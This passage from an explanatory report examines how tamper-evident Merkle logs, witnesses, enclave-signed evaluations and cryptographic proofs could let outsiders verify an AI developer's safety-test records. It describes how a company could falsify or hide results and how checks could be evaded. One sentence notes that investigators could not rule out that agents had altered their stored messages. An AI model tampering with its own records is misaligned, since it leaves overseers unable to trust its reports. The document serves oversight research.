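The company publishes only the root, 64. Suppose a manager later changes the report's 12% to 2%. The report's fingerprint changes from 31 to 38, the 70 above it becomes 91, the 46 becomes 67, and the root becomes 27, which no longer matches the published number. In this toy version, the manager could restore the root by also adjusting another record, but with a real hash method, finding such an adjustment is practically impossible.

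An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For the evaluation report, the proof consists of three fingerprints: 77, 92 and 26. A reporter computes 31 from the report, combines 31 with 77 to get 70, then 92 with 70 to get 46, and finally 46 with 26 to get 64, the published root. The reporter learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 records, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The manual for the logging program Quipu-Log gives the same figure for a million records.

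The root changes whenever the company adds records. Another short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the new tree still contains all the old records unchanged. The company also signs each root, so it cannot deny having published it (Transparency.dev, *Verifiable data structures*).

### What web certificates show

The web already relies on logs like this to check the certificates that identify websites. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, created false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers later proposed Certificate Transparency, a system in which issuers record certificates in public logs and website owners can search those logs for certificates they never requested. The system now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

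Certificate Transparency makes a false certificate visible to the website's owner, who knows that it is false, but it does not stop anyone from issuing one. Outsiders would see only hashes in an AI company's log and could not recognise a false or missing entry, so employees would have to check for these.

A dishonest company could also keep two logs. It could show its employees one with the 12% report and a regulator another with a 2% version. Each log would pass every check if examined alone. *NovaFabric* (2026) recounts that the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this danger and wanted browsers to compare the roots they received, but left the method for later. Other researchers then proposed having independent witnesses sign each root.

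Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. Suppose there are 15 witnesses, and readers accept a root only if ten have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need 20 signatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses would refuse to sign the second, so the company would need at least five dishonest ones. If readers accepted eight signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.

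Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices held by different custodians, though a single team is responsible for them all. Newer designs depend more on such outside checks. The IETF's July 2026 draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates*, would include the outside signatures and the inclusion proof in the certificate itself. But witnesses never read the entries, so their signatures are not evidence that an entry is true.

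### The evaluation report in a log

Suppose the AI company's software logs every evaluation report when the team saves it and publishes a new root each hour. The company keeps the reports, while the signed roots are kept by the witnesses, a regulator and the company's auditor. An employee who leaks a report with its random number and inclusion proof gives a reporter strong evidence that the company logged that exact file two weeks before the release, so the press office could no longer plausibly call it an AI forgery.

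This is better evidence than an ordinary timestamp, which a hoaxer can obtain for a fake. An employee with permission to add records could still log a false report, so each entry should also have its author's digital signature.

The log would also limit how the company could defend itself. If the company replied that a second test a week later had given 2%, it would have to show that record under a root from that week. The company could not backdate the record as it could an email, because witnesses would already have signed that week's root.

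A photograph of the report or a re-saved PDF would not match the log, but a regulator who obtained the original file could check it against the log. As with timestamps, logging each page separately would let a source prove that one page matches the log without disclosing the rest.

Obtaining the proof could expose the source. If 40 people opened the report and only one asked the company's server for an inclusion proof, the company would have an obvious suspect. The software could avoid this by automatically storing the proof with every report. Alternatively, a witness could publish the hashes of all the records. For 1,048,576 records the list would be about 34 megabytes, so an employee could download all of it at home and compute the proof privately. The random number would still have to be inside the report, because requesting it from the company could expose the employee too.

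Neither arrangement helps if the company logs a differently marked copy for each reader, because the entry matching the leaked copy would identify the source. In that case, a trusted examiner would have to check the proof privately.

### Records of training and of AI agents

Training logs and model weights are worth committing to as well as reports. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that a developer can edit or regenerate training logs afterwards without leaving evidence, and proposes publishing the logs' root hash on a blockchain. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes hashing each version of a model's weights together with the previous hash, so that altering an old version changes every later hash. The company could still recalculate all the later hashes after an alteration, so someone outside it must hold at least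 the latest one.

Witnessed logs would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who could not rule out that OpenAI's agents had altered their stored messages. If software had sent the log's root to witnesses every few minutes, the investigators could have detected later changes. They would still have had to find the false commands in the agents' transcripts, because the log would have preserved those along with the true ones. *NovaFabric* proposes a witnessed log for such records.

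### Test results signed by hardware

A log shows what the evaluation team reported, but the team could have reported the wrong figure. Trusted hardware can link the figure to the test if the test runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the owner cannot read it. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave.

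In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to sign test results. The signed statement ties the result to hashes of the model, the test questions and the grading code, and is designed to be published in a tamper-evident log. Users can then confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested. If the evaluation team's 12% had come with such a statement, nobody could change it to 2% or attach it to another model, though a fault in the grading code would still produce a wrong figure.

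The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models, so it produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12.

GPUs with enclaves have since removed much of that overhead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without revealing the questions to Google or the model's weights to the evaluators. They report that this added less than 5 percent to the computing. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

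The test still required considerable trust in Google. The model used proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect, and Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. The model was also small enough to fit on one GPU, while the largest models need many. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies.

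A company could also run a test many times and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one developer tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the top score. Signing each result would not prevent this unless the enclave also logged every run.

### Proofs about models and training

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a chip maker. The AI developer commits to a model's weights, then proves that this model produced a particular answer. Solberg (2026) did this in *Sable* for a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a 4,096-token text took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the answers in a safety test with 1,000 requests of the same length would take about 26 hours and cost $64.

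The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Its preferred next token matched the original model's in 86.3 percent of positions, so a proof about this version does not establish what the original would have written. Sable also reveals some information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, hides the weights and works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token, but an option checks a whole reply against a looser standard.

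Training is much harder to prove. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, takes about 1,000 times longer than the step itself. A run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by certifying only how well the finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. It cannot show which data the company used to train the model.

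| System | Model size | Reported time or cost | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues' enclave | 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | This model got this test result |
| Trask and colleagues' enclave | Not stated | Under 5% extra computing | The agreed software ran the test |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | This model produced this text |
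| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | This model would choose this next token |
| Fine-tuning proofs in Xia and colleagues' survey | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step | The company carried out this step as declared |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | The finished model performs as claimed |

Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet linked such proofs all the way from raw data to final answer, and each of these systems covers only one stage. A lone insider could not make the proofs without the model's weights. But if a company made them routinely during safety tests, an insider could leak a dangerous answer with proof that the company's model wrote it.

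### Where insiders fit among the technical checks

In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification for agreements between countries, each a largely separate way to check what a developer declares about its work.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips sign records of the work they do | Attackers may defeat them, and replacing flawed chips is expensive |
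| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A company may confine a secret to loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie convincingly |
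| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence by spying | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. People can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, since engineers, suppliers and maintenance staff might know if a company tampered with its chips or ran a secret data centre. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254, though AI may reduce the number of people such projects need.

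Insiders matter even more for something like the evaluation report, because the technical layers are designed to detect thousands of chips running for months. A safety test can use so little computation that a power meter would miss it, but the few dozen people who received the email would know about it.

Inspectors could also use hashes to check whether a company had given them the same declarations its staff had read. During supervised visits, they could take away only a hash of the staff's version and compare it with a hash of their own copy. If the company had shown its staff the 12% figure and given the inspectors 2%, the two hashes would differ.

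### False entries and missing ones

A log preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. If the evaluation team's manager enters a false figure of 2% on the first day, the inclusion proof for that report will still be valid. But the company then has to decide to lie before it knows what will leak, and its raw test answers, drafts and release documents must all be consistent with the lie from the start. If an insider says the entry is false, investigators also have a fixed version to compare with those other records.

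Keeping work out of the log is easier than falsifying it. Staff could run a test on an unlogged computer or discuss the result only in person. Software that logs every test automatically would make this harder, as would a rule that nobody may approve a release without citing logged results. Investigators could then look for releases with no logged test. Someone must still notice that a test is missing, and the most likely witness is an employee whose manager said to leave it out.

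For the same reason, a leaked report's absence from the log is weak evidence that the report was forged, unless outsiders have grounds to believe the log is complete.

Hashing records with random numbers protects trade secrets well, but competitors might infer from the number and timing of entries when a company was testing a new model. The company could hide this by publishing roots on a fixed schedule and adding dummy entries. The hashes need little storage. Even a million records a day would produce only about 12 gigabytes of hashes a year. Storing the records themselves costs more, though Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the text a model processes adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it.

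### Who would make companies do it?

A company that keeps such a log can no longer plausibly deny a genuine leak, and it gives its opponents in court better evidence. In return, it can show that its own records are not backdated and can more easily rebut forged memos. That may appeal to a company that expects its records to help it, but those whose records most need checking have the least reason to volunteer. Certificate issuers adopted public logs largely because major browsers began rejecting certificates without evidence of logging. AI developers would need similar pressure from a regulator, insurers or large customers.

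No AI law in force in the United States or the EU in early December 2026 appears to require developers to commit to their internal test records in this way. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep what they redact, but not to give outsiders a hash of it. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems call for automatic logs of how those systems operate, but do not require outside witnesses or cover a developer's internal safety tests as such. Other industries have stricter rules. American securities brokers, for example, must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail of every change.

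*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information, though nobody is required to follow the proposal. These auditors could use a witnessed log to check that a company had not written its files shortly before the audit.

Companies' own promises are weaker still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic promised in its policy to publish key materials from its evaluations, with sensitive details removed, but did not require any outside party to repeat the tests.
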